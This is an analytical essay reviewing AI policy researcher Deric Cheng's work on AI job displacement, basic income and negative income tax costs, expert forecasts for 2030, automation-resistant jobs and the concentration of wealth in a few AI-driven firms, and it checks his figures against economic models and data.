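# Deric Cheng on AI, Job Loss and the Future of Work

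## Cheng's first work on AI and income, 2024 to February 2025

Deric Cheng is an AI policy researcher who studies what would happen to people's incomes if machines did most of the work. Cheng argues that advanced AI could replace much human labor, weaken workers' bargaining power and concentrate wealth in a few companies, and that governments should start preparing now. Cheng developed this argument over about two years of essays, conference work and policy papers, beginning in 2024 with the cost of guaranteeing everyone an income and what experts expect AI to do to jobs by 2030.

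According to Cheng's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cheng began a career in software by prototyping for three years at Google's Interaction Lab and then became the fifth software engineer at Alchemy, which builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain. Cheng next became AI governance lead at Convergence Analysis, a think tank of about nine people, and wrote there about registries for AI chips and models and about how the US government might gain control over AI labs. Cheng then joined the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. Adrian Brown founded and runs the Trust, according to *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS. Cheng is the Trust's Director of Research, the title used in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social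 Contract After AGI* (January 2026), and also leads the AGI Social Contract, a consortium of experts working on economic policy.

Three terms recur in this work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. Labor displacement means people losing jobs or paid tasks to machines. It differs from unemployment because a displaced worker may find another job, perhaps at lower pay. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy after its invention, and it can take decades.

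The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It can fall without anybody taking a pay cut. If an economy earns $100 and workers receive $60, the labor share is 60%. If income then grows to $120 while pay stays at $60, the share drops to 50%.

### The price of a basic income

In May 2024 Cheng wrote about universal basic income (UBI), a popular answer to automation that would give everyone a regular cash payment, whatever their income or employment. The American politician Andrew Yang had made the idea familiar by proposing a "Freedom Dividend" of $12,000 a year. In *What you really mean when you claim to support UBI* (2024), a personal essay separate from the work for Convergence, Cheng is sympathetic to the aim but calls the usual argument for UBI "painfully simplistic".

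Cheng first calculates the cost of UBI. Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 330 million Americans would come to $3.96 trillion a year. The essay compares this with a federal budget of $6.1 trillion and mistakenly calls it an increase of about 40%. The increase would be 65%, and about 40% is the share that UBI would take up in the enlarged budget of $10.06 trillion. The correct figure strengthens Cheng's complaint that UBI is expensive, but the essay uses the wrong one in its discussion of taxes.

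By Cheng's figures, the government could not fully pay for UBI by closing other programs. Food stamps, unemployment benefits and similar income support cost about $450 billion, and Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security cost another $2.75 trillion. Abolishing all of them would still leave a shortfall of about $760 billion. It would also hurt the people UBI is meant to protect, because money that now goes to the unemployed, the sick and the poor would go to everyone, including those with good jobs.

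That leaves taxes, and Cheng imagines a Californian whose income taxes rise by 30%. Below about $46,000 of income, the $12,000 payment exceeds the person's whole tax bill, and the government sends a check for the difference. Between $46,000 and $125,000, the person gets a tax cut but no check. Above $125,000, the person pays more than today. Cheng is right to conclude that for much of the population UBI would amount to a complicated tax adjustment.

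The 30% rise would fall far short of paying for the scheme. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in 86% of the $4.4 trillion in federal revenue that Cheng cites, or about $3.8 trillion, so a 30% rise would bring in another $1.1 trillion. To raise the full $3.96 trillion, these taxes would have to slightly more than double. If tax bills follow a straight line between the two in the essay, the income above which people lose money would then fall from $125,000 to a little over $50,000. Much of the middle class would therefore be worse off, which the essay's example doesn't show.

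### A cheaper scheme, or the same one?

Cheng's alternative is a negative income tax (NIT), a payment to people below an income threshold that shrinks as they earn more. Someone with no income would receive $12,000, someone at $50,000 would receive nothing, and the payment would decline in a straight line between the two. Cheng takes a figure of 33% for the share of US households with incomes under $50,000, assumes that incomes spread evenly below that line, so that the average payment is half the maximum, and multiplies:

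$12,000 × 330 million × 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ $650 billion

The essay's main argument for an NIT is that it would provide a basic safety net at about one-sixth of the cost of UBI. This fraction is the product of the two assumptions (0.33 × 0.5 = 0.165) and would change if either of them did.

Cheng acknowledges that his estimate is rough and that incomes are not evenly spread, as it assumes. The formula also applies a share of households to a count of people. Poorer households tend to be smaller, so correcting this would lower the estimate. But the formula doesn't specify whose income counts. If the tax office assessed each person separately, a child or non-earning spouse in a wealthy family would have no income and qualify for the full $12,000, and the cost would be far higher than $650 billion.

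The comparison with UBI has a deeper fault. $3.96 trillion is a gross cost, the sum of all the checks before any tax comes back. $650 billion is a net cost, what remains after high earners have been left out. Yet Cheng also writes, correctly, that the government could design a UBI and an NIT to leave every person with the same money. Suppose it pays everyone $12,000 and collects an extra tax of 24 cents on each of the first $50,000 that a person earns:

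| Earned income | Payment under the NIT | Payment under UBI | Extra tax under UBI | UBI after extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $7,200 | $12,000 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
| $40,000 | $2,400 | $12,000 | $9,600 | $2,400 |
| $50,000 or more | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

The second and last columns match. On Cheng's assumptions, the extra tax recovers about $3.3 trillion of the $3.96 trillion, and both schemes leave the treasury $650 billion short. Cheng partly concedes this in the essay's summary, noting that higher taxes and credits would cancel much of the increase on paper. That leaves a narrower case for the NIT, which moves less money back and forth, doesn't change most people's tax returns, and may be easier for voters to accept. But tax offices usually calculate an NIT a year in arrears, while UBI arrives monthly and in advance, which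 matters to someone who has just lost a job.

The two schemes also have the same effect on the incentive to work, since a person who earns an extra dollar loses 24 cents of it under either one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, who expected UBI to lower labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) by 2 percentage points. Of these economists, 38% opposed UBI and 37% supported it, compared with 48% support among the general public. An NIT with the same payments and taper should raise the same concern about work.

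Cheng's figure of $650 billion is based on the income distribution of 2024, before any of the job losses that motivate the essay. If displacement doubled the share of people below the threshold, from 33% to 66%, the same formula would give about $1.3 trillion, assuming the newly poor had incomes spread evenly between zero and $50,000. If they all lost their entire income instead, each would receive the full $12,000, and the total would reach nearly $2 trillion, half the gross cost of UBI. If nobody earned anything, everyone would receive the maximum and the NIT would cost $3.96 trillion, the same as UBI. Targeting saves money only as long as most people still earn wages, which are also the source of most federal revenue.

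### The work condition

Cheng notes that the United States already has a limited NIT in the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), introduced in 1975. The credit lifted about 5.6 million people above the poverty line in 2018. It gives little to people without children, whose maximum credit in 2023 was $600, compared with $7,430 for those with three or more. It pays most to people earning roughly $10,000 to $25,000 and nothing to those with no earnings.

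The essay proposes raising the EITC for people without children and extending it to the unemployed, and describes both changes as relatively minor tweaks. The first may be minor, but the second removes the work requirement on which the program rests. Cheng more or less admits this a few paragraphs earlier, in describing an American aversion to "handouts" that runs through health care, pensions and food aid. Studies that Cheng cites attribute up to a third of the growth in single mothers' employment in the 1990s to the EITC, which had that effect because it rewarded work. Still, extending the credit to the unemployed is the change that matters for automation, because a credit that requires a job doesn't help people who have lost theirs.

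Cheng promised a second part on the larger question of how to tax the wealth that automation generates. In the essay's opening, Cheng suggests better enforcement of corporate income taxes across borders, and perhaps a progressive tax on the largest multinationals. No second part appears among the forum posts on Cheng's profile, and Cheng returned to the question only in April 2025, in an essay on a new social contract.

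### Threshold 2030

Planning a safety net for displaced workers requires some estimate of how many there will be. On October 30 and 31, 2024, Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus brought economists, AI policy specialists and professional forecasters to Boston for a conference called Threshold 2030. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, covered the $77,000 cost. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 participants, while Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports 25. They came from OpenAI, Google, the United Nations, the OECD, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere.

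The organizers gave participants three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the mildest, AI systems are better versions of 2024's chatbots and still act only when instructed. In the middle one, AI outperforms people at 95% of well-defined tasks but handles combinations of tasks badly and needs supervision. In the strongest, AI surpasses people at every kind of cognitive labor and could do nearly any job. Participants had to write about how each scenario would affect society, regardless of which they thought likely. For the strongest, they described unemployment as high as 40% and governments paying a basic income.

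In a separate exercise the same people forecast 2030 according to what they actually believed. They expected 9% fewer full-time programmers worldwide than in 2024 and 6% more physicians. They expected a stable labor share, and a rise in global unemployment that the report calls moderate and gives as 2%. (That could mean two percentage points or a fiftieth of the existing rate, which would be a much smaller change.)

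Much of the gap between 40% and 2% arises because the first question assumes AI becomes that strong, while the second includes the chance that it doesn't. A forecaster can therefore take the strongest scenario seriously and still give a low overall forecast. For example, a forecaster might give that scenario a one-in-twenty chance and expect 40% unemployment if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their average forecast would be 6.75%, and their median forecast would be 5%.

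Slow diffusion explains more of it. Participants thought that even very capable AI would take years to spread through firms, and one group listed the obstacles: access to the best models, regulation, lack of trust or of digitized data, and the cost of AI relative to a human worker. The conference also held a debate on the labor share. The side arguing that it would fall said AI was already shifting from helping workers to replacing them, for instance in call centers and content creation. The other side replied that little of this would show up by 2030, and that cheaper goods would raise what wages could buy. Participants converged on a roughly stable share, but were much less confident about the years after 2030.

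Threshold 2030 did not collect numerical forecasts of unemployment under its strongest scenario, so its results cannot separate doubts about AI's progress from doubts about its effects. A later survey by Karger and colleagues makes that separation possible. Its economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and acts at the level of highly competent chief executives. Under that scenario, they expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, a large drop by historical standards. But they forecast unemployment of only 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, but that explains only part of why the forecast is so low. Experts in the survey disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much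 less about how soon it would arrive.

The formal model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows for larger losses. In its extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In its modest case, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. Neither case is a prediction, and the results differ because the model makes different assumptions about AI's pace and disruptiveness.

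Forecasts from 25 or 30 invited people are very weak evidence of expert opinion. The participants weren't chosen at random, and a handful of different invitations could have moved the averages. The 40% figure is weaker still, since it comes from an exercise in imagination and is the top of a range. I don't discount the forecasts entirely, because people who spend two days discussing transformative AI are probably more inclined than most economists to expect upheaval, and even they forecast a fairly ordinary 2030.

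The conference was more useful for finding gaps. Participants knew of plenty of research on how AI might affect the economy but very little on how governments should respond, and Cheng and colleagues reported a "glaring lack" of work on concrete policies. In March 2025, Convergence Analysis went further and wrote, in a document that also asked for funding, that no organization was working on economic outcomes after AGI. That claim was too strong even then, given the long literature on basic income and negative income taxes that Cheng's own essay drew on. Still, the finding shaped their later work. Convergence started the AGI Social Contract project, and Cheng went on to guide thirty fellows in economic policy research. Other organizations have since taken up policy work. In July 2026, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compared eleven policies for Google DeepMind in *Economic Policy for AGI*. The same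 month, 46 participants in Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* workshop, held with the Windfall Trust, looked for measures that would make sense under both a slow and a fast transition.

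## Which jobs would remain for people, March 2025

The Threshold 2030 forecasts stopped at the end of the decade. In March 2025, Cheng looked further ahead in *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation*, which examines which jobs people would still have in an economy where AI outperforms them at all cognitive and physical labor. Cheng calls such AI transformative AI (TAI), a term that usually refers more broadly to AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

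Cheng thinks machines would take over most work, but that people would keep certain jobs. Cheng was arguing against two opposite views. One is that labor's share of income could fall to zero and practically no cognitive jobs would remain. The other, which Cheng finds among many economists and much of the political world, is that AI will mainly assist workers and nobody needs to worry much about mass displacement.

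Cheng assumes that AI has spread almost completely through a rich economy such as the United States, and leaves out work that people would keep only because they are cheap to hire, as in many poor countries. Some jobs on the list still survive because a robot would cost too much, even if it did the work better. Cheng presents the list as a light thought exercise, and its numbers are guesses that aren't based on data or a model.

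### Six kinds of work

Software developers, project managers and marketing strategists appear on the list as "intent communicators", people who tell AI systems what to make. They sit in meetings, interview customers, learn what nobody has written down and turn it into instructions. They may never work on the code, but they have to understand the system well enough to describe what should change. Their advantage shrinks as managers and customers get used to talking to the AI directly, and as more of the important conversations move online.

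Cheng guesses that an AI-run system, such as a company's programming division, would need 40–80% fewer people than its equivalent today. Cheaper systems would also lead to more of them, which Cheng says may offset the losses. How many more would it take? If each system needs a share *r* fewer workers, employment holds only if the number of systems multiplies by 1/(1 − *r*):

| Fewer workers per system | Growth in systems that keeps employment level |
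|---|---|
| 40% | 1.67 times as many |
| 60% | 2.5 times as many |
| 80% | 5 times as many |

It is easy to imagine demand for software growing by 67%, but much harder to imagine it growing fivefold. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a system and the AI is free. Cutting the staff by 80% then lowers the total cost by 40%, and to keep the same number of jobs, buyers would have to want five times as many systems at 60% of the old price. The remaining jobs would go mostly to senior people who understand the whole system, with few openings for beginners.

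Therapists, tutors, life coaches and travel agents now do much of their work online, where Cheng expects AI to eventually match the best people and often beat them. An AI therapist might cost a fifth to a fiftieth as much as a human one and take 80–90% of all requests, which would make human therapists a luxury. The effect on jobs depends on how many of the AI's clients would otherwise have seen a human therapist. If 100 people see a therapist today and 900 others who could never afford one start using an AI, AI has 90% of the requests and no therapist has lost a client. If the total stays at 100 and AI takes 90%, therapists lose 90 clients. Cheng expects demand to grow a lot but doesn't estimate how much.

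Cheng thinks nannies, primary school teachers, sports coaches and hospice caregivers are safer because their clients want a person in the room. Robots are expensive to build and can't make human eye contact, and people may distrust them simply for being robots. This protection weakens as robots get cheaper. Cheng also expects these occupations to grow as the population ages and more people look for such work. The second source of growth is worrying, since displaced workers would create extra jobs in childcare or coaching mainly by accepting lower pay.

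Judges, legislators, executives and military commanders would keep their posts because society wants a person to decide. Voters may believe that only people will look after other people's interests, and AI may be unreliable in unusual situations. Cheng expects resistance to fade slowly as AI builds up a good record, though law or public pressure might reserve some posts for people permanently. This is probably the most durable advantage on the list, because improvements in AI don't automatically remove it. But people could keep these jobs and still decide very little, for example if a judge approves whatever an AI recommends.

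Singers, actors, painters and memoirists have audiences who care that a person made the work or lived the story. Cheng guesses that AI might make 95–99% of content, but that work linked to people would draw a disproportionate share of attention and revenue. Music that depends mostly on technical skill, such as some electronic dance music, would have little protection from AI. A pop star might release largely AI-made songs under their own name.

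In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether buyers will pay extra for something made by a person. Participants designed small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others on its own. In the first of three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game and 37 cents to play a person's. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators also did worse than the AI. Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no detectable difference. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

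Buyers played these games for about a minute, and Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure how far the result applies to markets with superstars, such as music and books. The human designers also used AI for the code, so buyers never saw a purely handmade product, which may matter. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment with art prints in which exclusivity (one copy rather than many) raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-made work by only 21%. The advantage Cheng describes therefore looks plausible for unique works by artists buyers care about, but weak for the anonymous design work that supports many mid-level creative jobs.

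Violin makers, custom tailors and repairers of specialized equipment work in markets too small to repay the cost of developing a robot for each trade. Some of their customers will also pay more for handmade goods. Cheng gives no estimate for this group. Small markets may not protect these jobs from general-purpose robots, which Cheng expects eventually, because the cost of developing them could be spread over many trades.

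Plumbers, firefighters, construction workers, surgeons and janitors do varied physical work, often in a different place each time. Cheng thinks people could continue to do this work more cheaply than robots for a very long time, because they adapt easily and no company has to pay to build them. Cheng concedes that this advantage may last only until robots become cheap enough.

### When a robot costs less than a worker

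Cheng therefore expects automation to come in two phases. Cognitive work goes first, when AI surpasses people at it. Manual work follows when general-purpose robots cost less than the average unskilled laborer in a given country. That could take decades, even if transformative AI arrives within a few years. A company can copy a trained AI cheaply, but somebody has to build every robot, and its price depends on raw materials, factories and trade policy. Because the threshold also depends on local wages, rich countries would reach it long before poor ones.

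Figures from 2026 show how far away that threshold is. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) cites a securities filing by Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots. Agility puts the cost of its next robot at about $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. The robot costs $40 an hour on one shift of 2,000 hours a year, and $20 an hour on two shifts. Agility compares this with $30 an hour for a worker, so the robot has to run about 2,700 hours a year to break even.

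A year has 8,760 hours, so even a robot that never stopped would cost about $9 an hour. Employers who can hire people for less than that have no financial reason to buy one. This comparison also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would raise the break-even point to about 5,300 hours a year for each robot.

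Agility projects 120 hours a week, or about 6,200 a year, which would exceed even that threshold, but nobody has shown that customers can achieve it. According to *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, no customer had published a robot's price, working hours, need for human help and actual savings for the same project. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoids quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines were still in labs and showrooms.

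Cost can also delay the automation of work that machines can already do. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could do. It found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This supports Cheng's account of a long second phase and suggests that parts of the first could be slow too.

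### What the surviving jobs would pay

Cheng's taxonomy is mostly about the number of jobs and has little on wages, which can move in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that lost routine tasks to computers over about forty years. Software took over the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and arithmetic, and left the difficult ones. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell by 32% and wages rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the difficult tracking and pricing and left the counting and stocking. More people now qualified, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

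Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise that an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. For programmers, their framework predicts that AI will take over senior engineers' easy tasks and probably raise their pay. It also predicts that AI will take over the basic coding that was junior engineers' main skill, so entry-level pay will fall, but employment may grow as people with little technical training enter the field. Cheng, by contrast, expects few entry-level jobs of this kind. The historical data don't show which forecast is right, because machines took over only parts of these jobs in those decades.

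They also point out that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Cheng's list contains only today's occupations, so it may well miss some future ones. Under Cheng's assumptions, though, AI would outperform people at the new work too, and those jobs would need one of the same protections.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what happens to wages when machines can do every job. Restrepo assumes that AI can perform any task given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. The amount of a task that gets done is

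X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power that would replace one unit of labor. Suppose replacing an hour of someone's work takes 100 units of computing worth 20 cents each. An employer can then get that work from a machine for $20, so the person can't earn more than $20 an hour.

This ceiling doesn't fall to zero in the model, because a worker frees up computing power that has valuable uses elsewhere. This result depends on the assumption that α, the computing power needed to replace a person, eventually settles at a positive number. If better algorithms kept reducing α, the ceiling would keep falling.

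Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, sheltering people and making decisions, is essential to continued growth. Machines eventually do all of it, though people may work alongside them. Supplementary work, such as crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps judging, can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows. Some of it may remain entirely human, which fits several of Cheng's categories. But so many people are available for this work that its wages stay below the cost of replacing them with machines.

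In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, labor's share of income is H/(Q + H). H is the computing power that would replace all human workers, and Q is the computing power that the economy actually has. With total wages set at $100, the result looks like this:

| Computing power compared with H | Total wages | Total output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $100 | $200 | 50% |
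| 9 times | $100 | $1,000 | 10% |
| 99 times | $100 | $10,000 | 1% |

Cheng calls the prediction that labor's share of income will fall to zero "broadly inaccurate" and gives examples of jobs that would survive. Those examples don't refute the prediction, because everyone can have a job at the same pay in every row of the table. Pay could even rise as labor's share shrinks. In Restrepo's extension, where AI also does scientific research, the equations imply that better technology raises wages, but more slowly than output.

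The model doesn't predict when this would happen. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers could match the processing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains, so even the first row looks distant. But language models do some office work with far less computing than a brain uses, so for that work it could happen much sooner.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds Cheng's two phases to that model by assuming that physical work takes far more computing power to automate than cognitive work. In the example, machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92 years. Labor's share of income is half between those two points and falls to zero afterwards. The 92-year figure depends on computing power growing by only 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year, machines could do all physical work after about 27 years.

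Labor would keep a lasting share of income if some essential work had no machine substitute at any price. Restrepo doubts that such work exists, and asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI were as skilled as the world's best. Thompson and colleagues offer sport as a counterexample, since fans value human struggle and a machine can't replace the athlete. Imas expects people to spend more on services they value partly for the human provider as they get richer, which would keep the labor share above zero even if it falls. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points to directing AI, checking its output and bearing legal responsibility for it, which resembles the work of Cheng's intent communicators and decision-makers. On this account, unchecked AI labor would produce things that only appear useful and would damage the economy.

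Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers withdrew into a zone without AGI, they could produce what they did before and earn their old wages. A competitive economy must therefore pay workers as a whole at least that much. The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the AI economy would compete with the zone for them. It also covers only total wages. If algorithms improve suddenly while computing power is plentiful, workers whose last task is automated take an immediate pay cut, while others still earn a premium for skills AI lacks.

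Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers would benefit. They warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then stop receiving the full value of what they produce. Even in Restrepo's competitive economy, most income goes to whoever owns the computing power. Restrepo suggests sharing these earnings through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

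## Concentrated wealth and the case for making it a priority, April 2025 to January 2026

If most income went to the owners of computing power, a society that relies on wages to support its people and fund its government would be in trouble. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) describes such a society as an implicit bargain in which people work and pay taxes in return for income, security and a chance to get ahead. The essay introduced a series by economists, policy researchers and political thinkers, including Anton Korinek and Google DeepMind's Iason Gabriel.

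Cheng thinks AGI could break the bargain by replacing workers, whereas earlier machines mostly made them more productive. Similar jobs would disappear too, leaving more people to compete for the remaining work. Wages would stagnate or fall, and the gains would go to a small group of owners. Governments that depend on taxing wages would then lose revenue just as more people needed help.

Cheng goes too far in concluding that evidence "across the board" suggests most workers could lose out. Five months earlier, the participants in Cheng's own conference had forecast a stable labor share through 2030.

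### From lost jobs to lost taxes

Cheng cites studies from Oxford and the IMF for the claim that AI could directly replace 30–47% of jobs, but neither study measured that. The higher figure comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on the labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two" and didn't forecast how many people would lose their jobs.

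In a 2018 post on the LSE's business blog, the legal scholar Ewan McGaughey compared the hand-labeling to asking friends to guess football scores. His comparison leaves out the statistical model, which could only extend the researchers' guesses to more occupations.

The lower figure matches a 2024 IMF staff study, which found that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI. In roughly half of those, or 30% of all jobs, AI seemed more likely to take over important tasks than to help the worker. A job can lose important tasks and still exist, as the history of accounting clerks shows. The two figures also aren't the ends of a range, because they cover different countries, technologies and kinds of risk.

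Cheng next considers where displaced workers could go. Workers tend to move within clusters of related jobs, so a construction worker rarely becomes a programmer. In a hypothetical cluster of five office occupations with 200 workers each, one job in ten opens up every year. If one occupation disappears, 200 people compete for 80 openings a year in the other four, and the cluster could absorb them in two and a half years. If four disappear, 800 people compete for 20 openings a year, which would take 40 years. This example leaves out retirement, retraining and new applicants. The number of occupations that AI affects at once therefore matters as much as the number of jobs it affects.

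Cheng expects many of these people to move down into manual or gig work, which would lower pay there. Ambitious people from poor families would also lose a way to move up, because there would be fewer entry-level skilled jobs and less reward for being clever.

Cheng compares the result to Engels' pause, a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew much faster than wages. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. Wages then caught up over the rest of the century. In Allen's account, profits paid for investment, which eventually made workers more productive and better paid. That may not happen again if the new investment goes into machines that can also do the workers' next jobs.

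Cheng also warns that wages could fall below what people need to live on, which is much worse than a pause. Restrepo finds that total wages stay at least as high as before AGI if land and energy aren't scarce, which fits the milder outcome. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, expects the harsher one, in which AGI pushes wages toward zero and companies produce more and more goods that fewer people can afford. But owners also spend money, on consumption or on new data centers, so total demand need not collapse unless they save their profits and nobody invests them. Cheng's later scenario is closer to this, with fast growth and no economic collapse.

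The last step is taxation. Cheng points out that income and payroll taxes bring in 84% of US federal revenue and corporate taxes only 9%. The 84% overstates the dependence on wages, since Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and many business profits. Still, governments generally tax wages more heavily than capital income. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income, two rates invented for the example:

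| | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue | Revenue as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $60 | $40 | $24 | 24% |
| Wages stagnate, economy grows by half | $60 | $90 | $31.50 | 21% |
| Wages halve, economy grows by half | $30 | $120 | $27 | 18% |
| Wages halve, no growth | $30 | $70 | $19.50 | 19.5% |

In an Engels' pause, revenue rises more slowly than the economy. It rises here even when wages halve, as long as growth is strong. The "collapse of the tax base" that Cheng fears requires either falling wages without much growth or capital income that the government can't tax. If owners in the third case moved half of their income to where it couldn't be taxed, revenue would drop to $18, a quarter below today's level. The danger is real, but it depends less on the 84% than on whether governments can tax capital, which Cheng's later proposals address.

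Outside manual work and developing countries, Cheng expects all this to take "years, not decades", because AI can spread through digital networks faster than earlier technologies spread. The forecasters at Threshold 2030 were more cautious about how quickly companies would adopt it.

### One to three firms per sector

In October 2025, Cheng posted a draft scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes who would own this economy. In it, four to six technology giants in the United States and China dominate the most advanced AI over the next decade, because nobody else can afford the computing power and talent. Powerful AI becomes a commodity, and everyone has a "personal superintelligence" for almost nothing. Yet in each major region, only 10 to 20 "superstar firms" drive most new growth, with perhaps one to three in each sector.

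Some would be new companies built around a new technology, like the driverless taxi company Waymo. Others would be established companies, such as the large American health care provider Kaiser Permanente. They would employ very few people. A typical AI software company might bring in billions of dollars with a couple of hundred staff, and a large transport company might need thousands of technicians instead of millions of drivers. Robot makers would need more people and grow more slowly.

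Such firms could lower the labor share simply by growing. Suppose ordinary firms pay 70% of their income in wages and superstar firms pay 20%. The labor share is 60% if superstar firms earn a fifth of the economy's income, and 40% if they earn three-fifths.

Large technology companies are still far from Cheng's description. These figures come from their annual reports for 2024, the last full year before Cheng wrote the scenario, with Walmart's fiscal year ending in January 2025:

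| Company | Employees | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 2.1 million | $681 billion | $0.3 million |
| Amazon | 1.56 million | $638 billion | $0.4 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | 183,000 | $350 billion | $1.9 million |
| Meta | 74,000 | $165 billion | $2.2 million |
| Nvidia (fiscal 2025) | 36,000 | $131 billion | $3.6 million |

A company with 200 employees and $2 billion in revenue would earn $10 million per employee. Meta would have had to cut its staff by 78% to match that at its 2024 revenue. Revenue per employee rises from Walmart to Nvidia, as Cheng expects, but the measure exaggerates the trend. Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, and their workers don't appear in its headcount.

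There is an obvious tension in the scenario. If everyone has superhuman AI for almost nothing, why can't a thousand small companies compete with the giants? Cheng's first answer is scale. Companies today find it hard to grow because they have to hire, train and coordinate people, and AI would remove that limit. But it would remove much of the cost of starting a competitor as well. A firm's average cost per customer is

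average cost = *c* + *F*/*n*

where *c* is the cost of serving one more customer, *F* is the fixed cost of building the product, and *n* is the number of customers. Take *c* as $50, and compare a firm that has a million customers with one that has 100,000:

| Fixed cost | Large firm's cost per customer | Small firm's cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 | $1,050 |
| $10 million | $60 | $150 |
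| $1 million | $51 | $60 |

When AI makes a product cheaper to build, large firms lose most of their advantage. Economies of scale should therefore lead to concentration in industries where fixed costs stay high, such as training frontier models or running a national fleet of robotaxis. They are a much weaker reason to expect only one to three firms in accounting, design or tutoring.

Distribution is a better answer. Cheng notes that anyone can open an online shop, yet nearly all online shopping goes through major portals such as Amazon. An independent user of AI could have an excellent product and no customers. But the example supports only part of the scenario. By Amazon's own account, independent sellers make more than 60% of the sales in its store, so Amazon controls access to customers and charges for it without replacing the sellers. It also employs more than 1.5 million people. AI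 assistants that compare products for buyers might weaken such portals, unless the portals' owners also supply the assistants.

Cheng's third reason is proprietary data, which firms would use for research in their own field. This reason seems strongest in health care and transport, where patient records and driving data are hard to copy and a firm collects more of them as it grows. Free access to a superintelligence wouldn't give a competitor ten years of hospital records. Law also matters, since a government could block mergers or require firms to share data, but the scenario has little about either.

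Luke Drago of the startup Workshop Labs puts more hope in cheap AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse, w/ Luke Drago of Workshop Labs*, he recommends investing in open-source AI so that the owners of models can't collect excessive profits and political power. Cheng expects wealth to concentrate even if open-source models spread, as he thinks they will, because the profits would move to the firms that deploy AI in each sector. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a 2026 blog essay, goes further than Drago by disputing that the first lab to reach AGI would capture a windfall at all. Cheng could still be right if the labs compete away their profits but the firms using their models don't. If those firms do compete, customers get much of the gain through lower prices. Cheng's reasons for expecting them not to are plausible for some sectors but not for most of the economy.

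### Why start before the losses arrive

Cheng wants people who work on AI safety and governance to treat these economic risks as a priority. Workers have bargaining power because employers need them, and a strike is a threat only if it stops production. If AI can do the work, that threat disappears. Cheng mainly discusses how weaker bargaining power pushes people into worse jobs, but it can also reduce their political influence, because governments that need workers' taxes have a reason to listen to them. Waiting could therefore hurt workers, who would have to ask for a new settlement after losing much of their power to insist on one.

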